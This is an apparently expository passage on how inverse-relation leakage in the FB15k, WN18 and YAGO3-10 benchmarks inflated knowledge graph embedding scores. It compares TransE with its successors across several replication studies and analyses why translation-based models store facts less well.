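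The filter also ensures that an entity sharing a training triple with the entity in a test question is never the correct answer, whatever the relation. Suppose the training set has a person's place of death and the test set has their place of birth. If both are the same city, the filter drops the test question. In the questions that remain, the place of death is always wrong, so a model that has learned that people often die where they were born scores worse for it. This may be why adding direct links to the frequency model lowered its MRR from 0.235 to 0.226. It is unclear how much the effect hurts embedding models, or whether it hurts some more than others.

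Another of Toutanova and Chen's experiments shows how useful direct links can be when they are legitimate. They searched a large collection of web pages for sentences that mention two entities together, and added 6.6 million links based on the wording of those sentences. About 23% of the test triples had such a link. On these triples, the MRR of the model based on frequency and direct links rose from 0.193 to 0.396. A real system might well have evidence such as a sentence about two people or a related fact in the graph.

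The reverse triples left in WN18RR suggest that dropping the filter without replacing it would have been worse. A lower threshold in step 2 might have caught more near-duplicates and left less for the filter to remove, but Toutanova and Chen do not report trying one.

Guo and colleagues object more generally that questions about symmetric relations are easy, and that this is no reason to remove them. They worry that removing them encourages methods too specialised for this one task. Their own model fell further behind RotatE on FB15k-237 than on FB15k, although that does not make their argument wrong.

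The argument is right for related facts such as birth and death, because a system may well have one and need the other. A fair test should include such cases in realistic numbers. The argument is much less convincing for their own example, "contains" and "containedBy". Questions whose answer is already in the data in reverse hardly ever come up in practice, so they are unrealistic no matter how hard models find them.

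*KGATE* (2026), a software package for training embedding models, keeps the test questions but deletes the training triples that leak their answers through near-duplicate, inverse or Cartesian product relations. A model then has to answer from other facts. This is close to the advice of Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues to keep both halves of a pair on the same side of the split. It also avoids the bias against linked entities, provided that related but distinct facts stay in the training set. However, the results are not comparable with the FB15k-237 scores published since 2015.

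Akrami and colleagues also point out that Toutanova and Chen looked for overlapping pairs of relations, although Freebase's own reverse_property records would have identified the inverses exactly. An overlap rule can wrongly flag two distinct relations that happen to link nearly the same entities, and it can miss a true inverse pair that falls below 97% because FB15k lacks some of the triples. But the official records would not have been enough, because they do not cover near-duplicates, and on FB15k an overlap rule did about as well as the official list would have.

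The failure of inverse rules on FB15k-237 is not good evidence that the overlap method worked. The direct-link filter would have made those rules fail even if step 2 had missed half of the inverse pairs. Comparing the 237 relations with the official records from May 2013 would be a better check, but according to Li, the Freebase snapshot behind the dataset is no longer available.

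## Scores of TransE and its successors before and after cleaning

Neither Toutanova and Chen nor Dettmers and colleagues reported a score for TransE on FB15k-237. *Re-evaluating Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Akrami, Guo and colleagues, 2018) gave the first broad comparison, three years after the dataset appeared. It tested nine embedding models, including TransE, on both FB15k and FB15k-237. In 2020, Akrami and colleagues repeated the comparison, adding RotatE, TuckER and two other pairs of datasets. The 2020 paper is the usual source for the claim that TransE's successors lost their advantage.

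### Running other people's code

Both studies relied on code others had released. For TransE, the 2020 study used OpenKE, an open-source toolkit that implements many embedding models. Akrami's group ran ConvE, RotatE and TuckER in the code their developers had published. They ran DistMult and ComplEx twice on FB15k, once in OpenKE and once in the code of Trouillon and colleagues. For each dataset, they kept the settings the code's developers had used.

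This guards against running the newer models incorrectly, and the reruns came close to the published scores. On FB15k-237, RotatE reached an MRR of 0.337 against a published 0.338, TuckER 0.355 against 0.358, and ConvE 0.305 against 0.316. Errors in the reruns therefore can't explain why these models lost most of their lead. However, each codebase has its own loss function, vector size and negative examples, so a gap between two models also reflects how their developers chose to train them.

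In May 2021, Anadiotis confirmed in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2020 Paper* that a rerun reproduced the main results with small differences. The rerun took about two weeks and was done on the original group's server because the software was hard to install elsewhere and a reboot had interrupted an earlier attempt. It used the same code and settings, so it shows that the scores are repeatable but not whether other settings would have changed the ranking.

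### The 2020 scores

The table gives the MRR of each model on the two datasets and its lead over TransE. The figures for DistMult and ComplEx come from OpenKE because only OpenKE ran these two models on both datasets.

| Model | FB15k | Lead over TransE | FB15k-237 | Lead over TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.391 | | 0.288 | |
| DistMult | 0.423 | +0.032 | 0.238 | −0.050 |
| ComplEx | 0.516 | +0.125 | 0.249 | −0.039 |
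| ConvE | 0.698 | +0.307 | 0.305 | +0.017 |
| RotatE | 0.791 | +0.400 | 0.337 | +0.049 |
| TuckER | 0.790 | +0.399 | 0.355 | +0.067 |

Every score fell on FB15k-237, and every successor's lead over TransE shrank or disappeared. DistMult and ComplEx dropped below TransE, ConvE stayed slightly ahead, and RotatE and TuckER kept a clear but much smaller lead. Among the five successors, only RotatE and TuckER, which were practically tied on FB15k, swapped places. The main change in the ranking is that TransE moved from last place to fourth.

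The successors' margins over TransE shrank far more than the scores did, though some shrinkage would be unsurprising because lower scores leave less room for large margins. TransE lost 26% of its MRR from FB15k to FB15k-237, while RotatE lost 57%, about the same as ConvE and TuckER. If RotatE had also lost 26%, it would have scored 0.583 on FB15k-237 and led TransE by 0.295. Akrami and colleagues suspected that the successors had improved mostly on test triples with an inverse or duplicate in the training set, and checked which triples the gains came from.

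The gap between ConvE and TransE on FB15k-237 depends on the metric. ConvE ranked the correct answer first for 23.1% of questions, compared with 19.1% for TransE. Their Hits@10 scores were almost level, at 48.1% for ConvE and 47.5% for TransE. TransE had the better (lower) mean rank, 223 against 272, because it ranked fewer correct answers very low.

A model's age was generally a poor guide to its performance. TransR, a 2015 model, multiplies both entity vectors by a relation-specific matrix before applying TransE's translation. Its MRR on FB15k-237 was 0.314, higher than ConvE's, although ConvE had scored 0.227 higher than TransR on FB15k. AMIE, the rule-mining system, reached 0.308 on FB15k-237.

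### The ComplEx example

The 2020 paper illustrates the reversal with Hits@10. ComplEx scored 83.2% to TransE's 62.4% on FB15k, but 42.3% to TransE's 47.5% on FB15k-237. These figures overstate the reversal because ComplEx's two scores come from different code.

The paper lists three scores for ComplEx on FB15k: the published 84.0%, a run at 72.7% and a run at 83.2%. Only the 72.7% run also has a score on FB15k-237, 42.3%. In the 2018 results, OpenKE gave ComplEx 73.0% on FB15k and Trouillon and colleagues' code gave it 82.6%, so the 72.7% almost certainly comes from OpenKE and the 83.2% from the other code. OpenKE's own results support this, with 42.6% for ComplEx and 47.6% for TransE on FB15k-237.

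When all the scores come from OpenKE, ComplEx leads TransE by 10.3 points on FB15k and trails it by 5.2 on FB15k-237. The order still reverses, but the swing is 15.5 points, compared with 26.0 based on the quoted figures.

The lack of a 2020 run of the better code on FB15k-237 is a weak defence of ComplEx, because the same code ran there in 2018 and gave ComplEx a Hits@10 of 36.9%, below the 42.5% that TransE had at the time. ComplEx was marginally ahead in MRR in the same experiment, with 0.184 against 0.180.

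### What the 2018 study found

In the 2018 study, TransE had an MRR of 0.180 on FB15k-237, and DistMult and ComplEx scored higher or lower than that depending on the code used. Akrami and colleagues ran both models in four codebases, including the one for ANALOGY, a 2017 model related to both.

| Code | DistMult MRR | DistMult Hits@10 | ComplEx MRR | ComplEx Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenKE | 0.132 | 25.3% | 0.109 | 20.7% |
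| Trouillon and colleagues | 0.175 | 35.2% | 0.184 | 36.9% |
| ANALOGY | 0.215 | 37.6% | 0.209 | 36.7% |
| ConvE | 0.296 | 46.1% | 0.286 | 45.7% |

DistMult's MRR more than doubles from the first row to the last, although the scoring function is the same. Akrami's group attributed such differences to the length of the vectors and the choice of optimizer. OpenKE is the only code that also ran TransE, and there DistMult and ComplEx clearly trailed it. Their scores from the ConvE code are clearly higher than TransE's score from OpenKE.

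The 2018 paper compares the best run of each model and reports that DistMult and ComplEx still led TransE in MRR on FB15k-237, but by much less than on FB15k. DistMult scored 0.705 to TransE's 0.307 on FB15k, and 0.296 to 0.180 on FB15k-237. The two DistMult scores come from different code, the first from ANALOGY's and the second from ConvE's. The conclusion still holds within the ConvE code alone, where DistMult's lead over TransE fell from 0.341 to 0.116.

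The 2018 paper's text does not match its table on Hits@10. The text says TransE beats every successor except ConvE on FB15k-237. In the table, TransE scores 42.5%, while DistMult and ComplEx score 46.1% and 45.7% in the ConvE code. TransR and two similar extensions of TransE, TransH and TransD, also beat it by less than half a point each. The text is correct about ANALOGY, which scored 84.3% against TransE's 61.8% on FB15k but 37.4% against 42.5% on FB15k-237. Even ANALOGY, with an MRR of 0.213 on FB15k-237, scored higher than TransE on that measure.

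At face value, the two studies' results for DistMult conflict. Its best run in the 2018 study led TransE by 0.116 in MRR on FB15k-237, but in the 2020 study it trailed TransE by 0.050. Much of the change comes from TransE, whose MRR rose from 0.180 to 0.288 between the studies, with the same scoring function and a newer copy of the same toolkit. That increase of 0.108 is larger than any successor's lead over TransE in the 2020 table.

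The likely reason is a change of settings. OpenKE now supplies settings chosen for high Hits@10 on FB15k-237, and its listed results for TransE, DistMult and ComplEx are all within 0.3 points of the 2020 figures. The 2018 scores from the same toolkit were 5 to 22 points lower. DistMult and ComplEx also improved with the new settings, but on FB15k-237 neither reached the scores already obtained with the ConvE code.

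The 2018 study compared a badly trained TransE with a well-trained DistMult, while the 2020 study compared a well-trained TransE with a DistMult that was well short of its best. Across the two studies, the best MRR on FB15k-237 is 0.296 for DistMult, 0.288 for TransE and 0.286 for ComplEx. These differences mean little when a change of settings can move a score by 0.1. On FB15k, the same runs or their counterparts score 0.648 for DistMult, 0.391 for TransE and 0.623 for ComplEx. DistMult and ComplEx therefore lost almost all of their lead over TransE on FB15k-237, and it is unclear whether they fell behind it.

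Dettmers and colleagues reported that ConvE led DistMult by 0.084 on FB15k-237 (0.325 against 0.241). When Akrami's group ran both models in the ConvE code, the lead was 0.014. The published DistMult used a different loss and scored triples one at a time, so ConvE's training recipe probably accounted for much of its lead.

### A third codebase

Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with DGL-KE, a framework for training on very large graphs. On FB15k, they measured an MRR of 0.63 for TransE, 0.68 for DistMult and RotatE, and 0.74 for ComplEx. On FB15k-237, TransE, DistMult and RotatE all scored 0.24 and ComplEx scored 0.23, while TransE had the highest Hits@10, at 44%.

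This confirms that the margins disappear in code that neither earlier study had used. It is weaker evidence about RotatE, whose 0.24 is far below the 0.337 that its original code achieves. The settings came from DGL-KE's developers and seem to have suited RotatE badly. TransR's 0.57 on FB15k-237 in these runs looks like an error. TransR scored 0.314 in the 2020 study, where no model exceeded 0.355, and the paper does not explain the higher result.

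According to Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues, inverse triples had led to a "faulty and even reversed comparison" of the models' strengths. The word "faulty" fits all three sets of experiments. The ranking against TransE was reversed for DistMult and ComplEx in the OpenKE runs, and for ANALOGY in Hits@10, but the best available runs of RotatE and TuckER beat TransE on both datasets.

### Results by type of relation

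TransE's geometry should make it less accurate where one entity has many correct partners, and an average over all questions could hide this weakness. In the 2020 study, Akrami and colleagues broke down Hits@10 on FB15k-237 by relation type. They counted a side of a relation as "one" if it averaged fewer than 1.5 entities for each entity on the other side.

TransE came second to RotatE on one-to-one relations. It found 55.2% of both heads and tails, against 59.4% and 58.9% for RotatE. TuckER equalled TransE on heads and was slightly lower on tails. ConvE found only 27.6% and 26.6%, about half of TransE's figures. The test set has only 192 one-to-one triples, which give 384 questions. RotatE led TransE by 15 questions and TuckER trailed TransE by 5, so the exact order of these three means little, but the gap between TransE and ConvE is too large to dismiss.

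TransE beat both DistMult and ComplEx on all four relation types, for heads and for tails, so the reversal in OpenKE was not due to a few unusual relations. Its lead was widest in predicting the heads of one-to-many relations, where it scored 60.4% against DistMult's 43.6% and ComplEx's 36.7%. On many-to-many relations, which make up 72% of the test triples, it led by 3.6 to 4.6 points.

TransE does show its expected weakness when compared with the strongest models. Every model scored lowest on the tails of one-to-many relations, where TransE ranked the right answer in the top ten for 9.6% of questions, RotatE for 13.6% and TuckER for 15.6%. The heads of many-to-one relations were the next hardest, at 11.7%, 17.1% and 21.5% respectively. On the tails of many-to-one relations, which are easier to predict, the three models were within about three points of each other.

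Large relative gains on the hard side contribute less to the overall score than their size suggests. TuckER answered about 2,600 more of the 40,932 questions within its top ten than TransE did, calculated from the percentages and the number of triples of each type. Roughly 1,900 of these came from many-to-many relations, 560 from many-to-one and 145 from one-to-many, which is close to each type's share of the test set. TuckER is therefore somewhat better across most of FB15k-237, not just on one kind of relation.

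In the same study, TuckER had the best MRR on 91 of the 224 relations in the test set, RotatE on 55, AMIE on 49, TransE on 19, ConvE on 15, DistMult on 6 and ComplEx on 5, with ties counted for each tied model. These counts give small and large relations equal weight, which probably helps TransE against ConvE. Still, TransE remained the best choice for some relations after six years of successors.

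### WordNet: a wide margin with a leak still open

WN18 comes from WordNet, a dictionary database that links words by relations such as "has part" and "part of". It was even leakier than FB15k. Fourteen of its 18 relations form seven inverse pairs, three more are symmetric, and 93% of its test triples have their reverse in the training set. WN18RR still has the symmetric relations. The 2020 study's table of MRRs also includes YAGO3-10 and its cleaned version, which have a different flaw.

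| Model | WN18 | WN18RR | YAGO3-10 | YAGO3-10-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.521 | 0.224 | 0.504 | 0.190 |
| DistMult | 0.759 | 0.371 | 0.448 | 0.161 |
| ComplEx | 0.902 | 0.398 | 0.455 | 0.162 |
| ConvE | 0.945 | 0.429 | 0.542 | 0.204 |
| RotatE | 0.950 | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.214 |
| TuckER | 0.950 | 0.451 | 0.496 | 0.207 |

On WN18RR, every successor stayed far ahead of TransE in MRR. RotatE's relative lead grew, from 1.8 times TransE's MRR on WN18 to 2.1 times on WN18RR. In Hits@10, however, TransE ranked second of the six models with 51.0%, behind RotatE (57.3%) and ahead of ConvE (50.4%), TuckER (50.2%), DistMult (47.5%) and ComplEx (47.4%).

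The two metrics diverge because TransE rarely ranks the correct answer first on WN18RR. It did so for 5.1% of questions, compared with 29.1% for DistMult and 42.5% for RotatE. AmpliGraph, a separate software library, had a similar result in its own tests. Its TransE ranked the correct answer first 3% of the time, in the top three 38% and in the top ten 52%, compared with 43%, 48% and 54% for its DistMult.

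Symmetric relations probably explain this jump between first and third place. One of them, "derivationally related form", links words such as "question" and "inquire" in both directions. TransE can fit such a relation only with a vector r close to zero. The sum h + r is then almost equal to the head vector h, so the best-scoring candidate for the query (question, derivationally related form, ?) is "question" itself. Filtering removes this candidate only if the dataset contains a triple linking the word to itself, so the correct answer can come second even when it is very close to h + r.

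If TransE ranked the answer first instead of second on the 1,052 symmetric test triples whose reverse is in the training set, its MRR would rise by 0.168, two thirds of RotatE's lead of 0.252. A simple rule ranks the answer first for 97.9% of the test questions on the three symmetric relations. Akrami and colleagues also suggest that the reverse triples kept in this dataset could explain the wider margins on it.

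The rest of WN18RR is much more like FB15k-237. None of its one-to-many or many-to-one relations is symmetric, and they have 1,962 test triples in total. On these triples, TransE had a higher Hits@10 than DistMult and ComplEx in predicting both heads and tails. It scored higher than ConvE on many-to-one relations but lower on one-to-many relations, and was about level with TuckER overall. Only RotatE was better throughout, by 6 to 13 points. WN18RR is therefore good evidence that RotatE improved on TransE at tasks harder than reversing a triple, but poor evidence that the other successors did.

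Rossi and colleagues note that 212 entities in the WN18RR test set never occur in training, which makes about 6.7% of the test facts impossible to predict sensibly. This lowers every model's score without obviously favouring any of them.

### YAGO3-10: duplicates that an inverse rule cannot find

YAGO3-10, which was supposed to be clean, contains facts about 123,182 entities from YAGO3, a knowledge graph derived mainly from Wikipedia, and has over a million training triples. Dettmers and colleagues recommended it after their inverse rule scored an MRR of only 0.01 on it. Rossi and colleagues took the low score as a sign that it did not share the leakage of FB15k and WN18.

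An inverse rule can detect only triples that run in the opposite direction. YAGO3-10 has two relations, "is affiliated to" and "plays for", that often link the same athletes to the same teams in the same direction. These relations account for 65% of its training triples, and 2,561 of its 5,000 test triples have a duplicate in the training set. Akrami and colleagues' overlap rule ranked the correct answer first for 51.6% of questions, compared with 46.2% for ConvE, the best embedding model on this measure. RotatE's MRR was 0.612 on the two duplicate relations and 0.304 on all the others.

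YAGO3-10-DR is a version of YAGO3-10 that omits "plays for", keeps only one direction of each symmetric pair in the training set, and drops test and validation triples with symmetric relations if a training triple links the same two entities. TransE's MRR fell from 0.504 on YAGO3-10 to 0.190 on YAGO3-10-DR, and the other models' scores fell about as steeply.

Unlike on FB15k, the successors had little or no lead over TransE on YAGO3-10 before cleaning. TransE was ahead of RotatE and TuckER on YAGO3-10, but behind them by 0.024 and 0.017 on the cleaned version, YAGO3-10-DR. ConvE's lead over TransE shrank from 0.038 to 0.014. DistMult and ComplEx scored below TransE on both versions in OpenKE, but slightly above it on both in Trouillon and colleagues' code. TransE's Hits@10 of 32.3% on YAGO3-10-DR was second to RotatE's 33.2%.

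A leak can inflate all the models' scores without favouring the newer ones, possibly because TransE can easily handle same-direction duplicates by giving the two relations nearly the same vector. YAGO3-10-DR supports the finding that the successors' advantage is small on clean data, but not the claim that leakage always creates a false advantage.

### The full Freebase

On the full Freebase, removing the leak from inverse triples can widen the gap between models. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues compared two versions that, like FB15k, had concatenated relations in place of mediator nodes. With the inverse triples, TransE had an MRR of 0.94 and RotatE 0.96. Without them, TransE had 0.67 and RotatE 0.80, so RotatE's lead grew from 0.02 to 0.13. In the two versions that kept the mediator nodes, it grew from 0.06 to 0.16.

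The scores with inverse triples were so close to the maximum of 1 that no model could have been far ahead of TransE. On FB15k, TransE scored 0.391, so other models could score much higher. Whether a leak exaggerates or hides the difference between two models therefore depends partly on how much of the leak the weaker model can already use.

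## Why inverse pairs helped the successors more than TransE

Most of FB15k's test answers leak through inverse pairs, and TransE gained less from them than its successors did. One guess is that TransE cannot represent inverse relations. *Hyperbolic Hierarchical Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Link Prediction in Low Dimensions* (2022), for example, lists inversion among the patterns that translational models cannot fully capture, and presents RotatE as the first model to fix this.

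TransE can represent inverse relations exactly, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain why inverse pairs helped it less than its successors. A more likely reason is that TransE was worse at storing which individual entities belong together.

### Inverse and symmetric relations in each model

Let r be the vector for "directed by" and r′ the vector for its inverse, "film". A model represents the inverse exactly if (t, r′, h) always gets the same score as (h, r, t). Four of the scoring functions have a simple solution:

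- **TransE:** r′ = −r, because ‖t − r − h‖ = ‖h + r − t‖.
- **DistMult:** r′ = r, because the order of the factors in Σᵢ hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ doesn't matter.
- **ComplEx:** r′ = r̄, the complex conjugate. The sum for the inverse triple is then the conjugate of the original sum, and the two have the same real part.
- **RotatE:** r′ = r̄ again, which here means rotating by the opposite angles. ‖t ∘ r̄ − h‖ = ‖h ∘ r − t‖, because rotating both points by the same angles doesn't change the distance between them.

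To represent a relation's inverse, TuckER needs the transpose of that relation's matrix, which it can produce if its shared prototypes can be combined to form it. ConvE has no comparable formula for inverses, and Sun and colleagues left it out of their analysis as "a black box".

A symmetric relation is its own inverse, so its vector must be zero in TransE and real-valued in ComplEx, and its rotation angles must be 0 or 180 degrees in RotatE. Any vector works in DistMult.

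Sun and colleagues say that TransE can model inversion but DistMult cannot. DistMult's real problem is that it gives a triple and its reversal the same score. This produces false answers in WordNet, where if "poodle" has the hypernym (broader term) "dog", DistMult also gives a high score to "poodle" as a hypernym of "dog". On FB15k the problem is mostly harmless because the reversed triple rarely competes with a correct answer. For example, a film cannot direct a person. Sun and colleagues make the same point using nationality.

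Sun and colleagues blame TransE's weak FB15k result on symmetric relations, and a survey, *Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024), still lists symmetry as the weakness of translational models. But they also observe that the heads and tails of most FB15k relations have different types, such as films and people, and a relation between different types cannot be symmetric. If they are right, symmetry can explain only a small part of the gap.

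### Leaked questions as a memory test

If TransE has learned that r′ = −r, it ranks the candidates for the test question (A Room With A View, directed by, ?) in exactly the same order as for (?, film, A Room With A View), which comes from a training triple. Once a model has learned which relations are inverses, its accuracy on leaked questions therefore depends on how well it fits its training triples.

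TransE should learn inverse relations easily in training. Two inverse relations r and r′ link the same entity pairs in opposite directions, so the vector for r′ has to match the same differences between entity vectors as r, with the sign flipped. The experiments on the full Freebase also suggest that TransE uses inverse pairs, because removing them lowered its accuracy about as much as it lowered ComplEx's.

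Tran and Takasu's *Analyzing Knowledge Graph Embedding Methods from a Multi-Embedding Interaction Perspective* (2019) measured recall directly by scoring models with similar numbers of parameters on both the training and test triples of WN18. In that dataset, 93% of test triples have their reverse in the training set.

| Model | MRR on training triples | MRR on test triples |
|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.917 | 0.796 |
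| ComplEx | 0.996 | 0.937 |
| CP | 0.994 | 0.086 |
| CP with reversed copies | 0.995 | 0.937 |

CP is an older model that uses DistMult's product but gives every entity two vectors, one for its role as head and one for its role as tail. It fits its training triples almost perfectly but still fails on the test set, probably because nothing ties the two vectors together, so learning a triple does not help it predict the reverse. Adding a reversed copy of each training triple fixed this. A model therefore needs both to fit the training triples well and to apply what it learned about a pair of entities to the inverse relation. TransE can apply it to the inverse relation, so its weakness is probably in fitting the training triples, although Tran and Takasu did not test this.

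### Three actors and three films

TransE cannot fit some sets of pairs exactly without also predicting false ones. Suppose actor 1 appears in films 1 and 2, actor 2 in films 2 and 3, and actor 3 in films 3 and 1. If h + r = t held exactly for these pairs, films 1 and 2 would have the same vector, because each would equal actor 1's vector plus the relation vector. Films 2 and 3 would also have the same vector, because both are paired with actor 2. TransE would then predict that every actor appeared in every film, which is wrong for three of the nine possible pairs.

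*MQuinE* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "Z-paradox", after the shape of the links involved. In one example, Aamir Khan and R. Madhavan both acted in *Rang De Basanti*, and Madhavan also acted in *Dumm Dumm Dumm*. A model that fit these links exactly would also predict, wrongly, that Khan acted in *Dumm Dumm Dumm*. The paper proves that the problem affects every model that scores a link by the distance between a point computed from the head and relation and a point computed from the tail and relation. RotatE is such a model, so the paradox cannot explain why it beat TransE on FB15k.

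Link prediction only requires an actor's own films to be nearer to the translated actor than the other films are, not an exact fit. If the three films are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and each translated actor is at the midpoint of the side between that actor's films, then every correct pair is at distance 1 and every wrong pair is at distance √3 (about 1.73). TransE therefore ranks all the pairs correctly, whether the actor or the film is missing. A long relation vector keeps the actors' original points far from the films, so no actor is returned as the answer to a question about films.

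This solution needs two dimensions. On a line, one film always lies between the other two, and some actor appears in both outer films. That actor's translated point is at least as close to the middle film as to the farther of the outer films, so TransE cannot rank both outer films above the middle one.

TransE also requires entity vectors to have length 1. In three dimensions the example still works with the films on a circle of radius 0.6 at height 0.8, the actors on a matching circle at height −0.8, and a relation vector of length 1.6 pointing straight up. Each translated actor lands on the films' circle halfway between its two films, 0.6 from each and 1.2 from the third. The ranking is correct, but the gap of 0.6 is smaller than the margin of 1 that Bordes and colleagues used on FB15k, so the loss is still positive and training keeps changing the vectors. Wider circles would increase the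 gap, but they would also shorten the relation vector and bring the actors' original points closer to the films.

DistMult can handle the same example with three numbers per entity. Let the actors be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and let the relation be (1, 1, 1). The score of an actor with a film is then just one of the film's three entries, so the films' vectors can reproduce any table of scores at all. (A fourth entry can stop films from ranking as actors and actors as films.)

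For a single relation, DistMult is only slightly more flexible than TransE. Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta (2019), in *What relations are reliably embeddable in Euclidean space?*, count a relation as stored if every correct tail lies within some threshold distance of the translated head and every wrong tail lies farther away. They prove that translation can store any relation without directed cycles, given enough dimensions. Translation fails on a cycle of three or more, such as rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, because each step must make progress in the direction of the relation vector and so the steps can't return to their starting point. A relation from actors to films has no such cycles.

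Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta also compare embeddings based on distance with embeddings based on inner products, allowing each entity one vector as head and another as tail. The minimum number of dimensions the two kinds need differs by at most 1. This result also applies to TransE and DistMult for actors and films, because each entity there has only one role and so needs only one vector. Entities with many partners may be harder to store precisely. If no entity has more than D partners, Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta can guarantee that the squared distances of wrong pairs exceed those of correct pairs by a fraction of at least 1/D, a small margin when D is large.

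### Several relations between the same entities

TransE has a more serious limit when several relations connect the same people and films. With straight-line distance, its squared distance expands to

‖h + r − t‖² = ‖h − t‖² + 2r·h − 2r·t + ‖r‖²

where the dot stands for the inner product. Only the first term on the right depends on how the head and tail match, and r does not appear in it. The relation vector can make a film a more likely answer for everyone, but it cannot change which person goes with which film.

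Suppose each of the three actors also directed the one film they did not appear in. TransE with straight-line distance then cannot rank both relations correctly in any number of dimensions, whatever the loss. For "acted in", the two films each actor appeared in must be nearer than the third, and for "directed" the third must be nearest. For each relation, we can sum the squared distances over the three people, once for the films they directed and once for one film each acted in, chosen so that both sums include every film once. The terms containing r have the same total in both sums, so they cancel in the comparison. "Acted in" then requires the total of ‖h − t‖² to be smaller for the acting pairs, while "directed" requires it to be smaller for the directing pairs, which is a contradiction.

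DistMult avoids the conflict by storing information about acting in some positions of the vectors and about directing in others, with each relation vector set to zero in the positions it does not use. In RotatE, the relation also affects how the head and tail match. RotatE's squared Euclidean distance is ‖h‖² + ‖t‖² minus twice the ComplEx score, in which r multiplies every product of a head entry and a tail entry.

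TransE can also avoid it if distance is the sum of absolute differences. If a relation shifts one coordinate so far that hᵢ + rᵢ − tᵢ is positive for every pair, the absolute value has no effect, and that coordinate no longer matches particular heads with particular tails. A relation can therefore switch off coordinates that another relation uses, though this requires longer vectors. Sun and colleagues used this distance for all their distance-based models, including a retrained TransE that reached an MRR of 0.735 on FB15k, not far below RotatE's 0.797.

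How well TransE stores pairs thus depends on its dimension, normalization, loss and distance function, as well as on the idea of translation. The conflict between the acting and directing relations is a plausible reason for TransE's poor recall on FB15k, where films have directors, producers and actors, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the gap it explains.

### The dispute over TransE's limits

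In *On Multi-Relational Link Prediction with Bilinear Models*, Wang, Gemulla and Li (2018) attribute TransE's limits to its scoring function. They call a model universal if, with enough dimensions, it can produce any ranking of entity pairs for every relation. RESCAL is universal with one dimension per entity. TransE is not universal at any size because, for each relation, it gives every triple that links an entity to itself the same score, −‖r‖², where r is the relation's vector. It therefore cannot rank election candidates who voted for themselves above those who did not.

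This proof is valid, but it explains the FB15k results poorly because questions about films and directors don't depend on such self-links. DistMult is not universal either, yet the leak helped it a great deal. Universality is also hard to achieve at practical model sizes. Wang and colleagues show that a bilinear model, the family that includes RESCAL, DistMult and ComplEx, needs at least about a thirty-second as many dimensions as there are entities to be universal, or 467 for FB15k. Their guarantee for ComplEx requires one dimension per entity for every relation, about 20 million in total.

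*Loss-aware Pattern Inference* (Nayyeri, Xu and colleagues) argues that many of TransE's supposed limits rest on a wrong assumption. The proofs assume that h + r = t, but the loss functions in actual use only push the distance of a true triple below some bound. The paper proves that, under this weaker condition, TransE can represent a symmetric relation with a nonzero vector. For example, if r has length 3 and the loss accepts distances up to 5, the embeddings of two spouses can be 4 apart, at right angles to r, because the triple's distance is then √(3² + 4²) = 5 in both directions.

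The proof works for a threshold but not for a ranking. In the same example, the head's own point is 3 away from h + r, so the model ranks each person above their spouse as the answer. With straight-line distance, this happens in at least one direction for every symmetric pair with distinct points, because the squared distances to the correct answer average ‖h − t‖² + ‖r‖² over the two directions, while the head's own squared distance is always ‖r‖².

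In experiments by Nayyeri and colleagues, changing the loss improved TransE a lot on FB15k-237 but did not overcome its problem with symmetry on WN18RR. On FB15k-237, TransE had an MRR of 0.274 with a loss that pulls true triples towards a distance of exactly zero. With a loss that only sets an upper bound on that distance, it reached 0.323, close to RotatE's 0.330 with the same loss. On WN18RR, where many test triples are symmetric, TransE scored 0.235 with the upper-bound loss, against 0.478 for RotatE. A version of TransE with complex numbers, which can represent symmetric relations exactly, reached 0.443.

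Other measurements also make it hard to attribute a model's score to a single missing ability. Liu and colleagues sorted the FB15k-237 test triples by how strongly the Z-paradox should mislead a model. They classed 35% as hard, which roughly means that at least ten wrong answers had more misleading links than the right one. TransE's Hits@10 was 64.0% on the easy triples and 41.9% on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues attribute such drops to the paradox, but DistMult, which they list as free of it, fell further, from 63.2% to 37.2%, so the hard triples are probably difficult for other reasons as well.

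Jin, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared seven models, including TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and RotatE, in *A Comprehensive Study on Knowledge Graph Embedding over Relational Patterns*. They mined rules from the training data to sort test triples by pattern, such as symmetric, inverse or compositional (where two relations in a row imply a third). On triples with a given pattern, models that can represent the pattern in theory did not reliably beat models that cannot. When one model was much better overall, it was better on every pattern. These results are more consistent with a general difference in how well models store facts than with a specific advantage on inverses.

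### Where the successors beat TransE

Akrami and colleagues suspected that the successors improved mainly on redundant triples. To check this, they took the FB15k test triples on which each successor beat TransE and counted how many have an inverse or near-duplicate in the training set.

| Successor | Share by MRR | Share by Hits@10 | Share by top-ranked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 85.9% | 90.8% | 95.2% |
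| ComplEx | 84.7% | 90.1% | 95.0% |
| ConvE | 78.0% | 87.1% | 91.1% |
| RotatE | 78.2% | 88.4% | 94.4% |
| TuckER | 78.9% | 87.8% | 93.7% |

They take these figures as confirmation, but most FB15k test triples have such a partner anyway, so a successor would have a high share even if its wins were spread evenly over the test set. By their own counts, inverses alone cover 70.3% of the test triples. Adding the near-duplicates in both directions brings the total to 78.0%, or less if some triples have more than one kind of partner.

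By MRR, the shares for ConvE, RotatE and TuckER are at or barely above the top of that range. If the base rate is 78%, these models beat TransE about as often on triples without a partner as on triples with one. Even if it is 70%, they beat TransE only about one and a half times as often on triples with a partner as on those without. The evidence that inverse pairs helped is somewhat better for DistMult and ComplEx, whose shares are about 7 to 16 points above the base rate.

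The shares measured by top-ranked answers, 91 to 95%, are much stronger evidence. They imply that a successor was roughly three to eight times as likely to beat TransE on a triple with a partner as on one without, depending on the model and the base rate. The two measures probably differ so much because MRR counts any improvement as a win, even a move from 40th place to 39th. Such small gains can occur on any triple, whereas a leaked answer should move the correct entity to first place.

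ConvE's wins over TransE may be concentrated on redundant triples partly because top ranks are easier to reach there. On relations without any redundancy, ConvE ranked the answer first for 37.3% of questions. If it did equally well on all test triples without a partner, then triples with a partner account for about 82 to 86% of the answers it ranked first. They account for a larger share of its wins over TransE, 91.1%.

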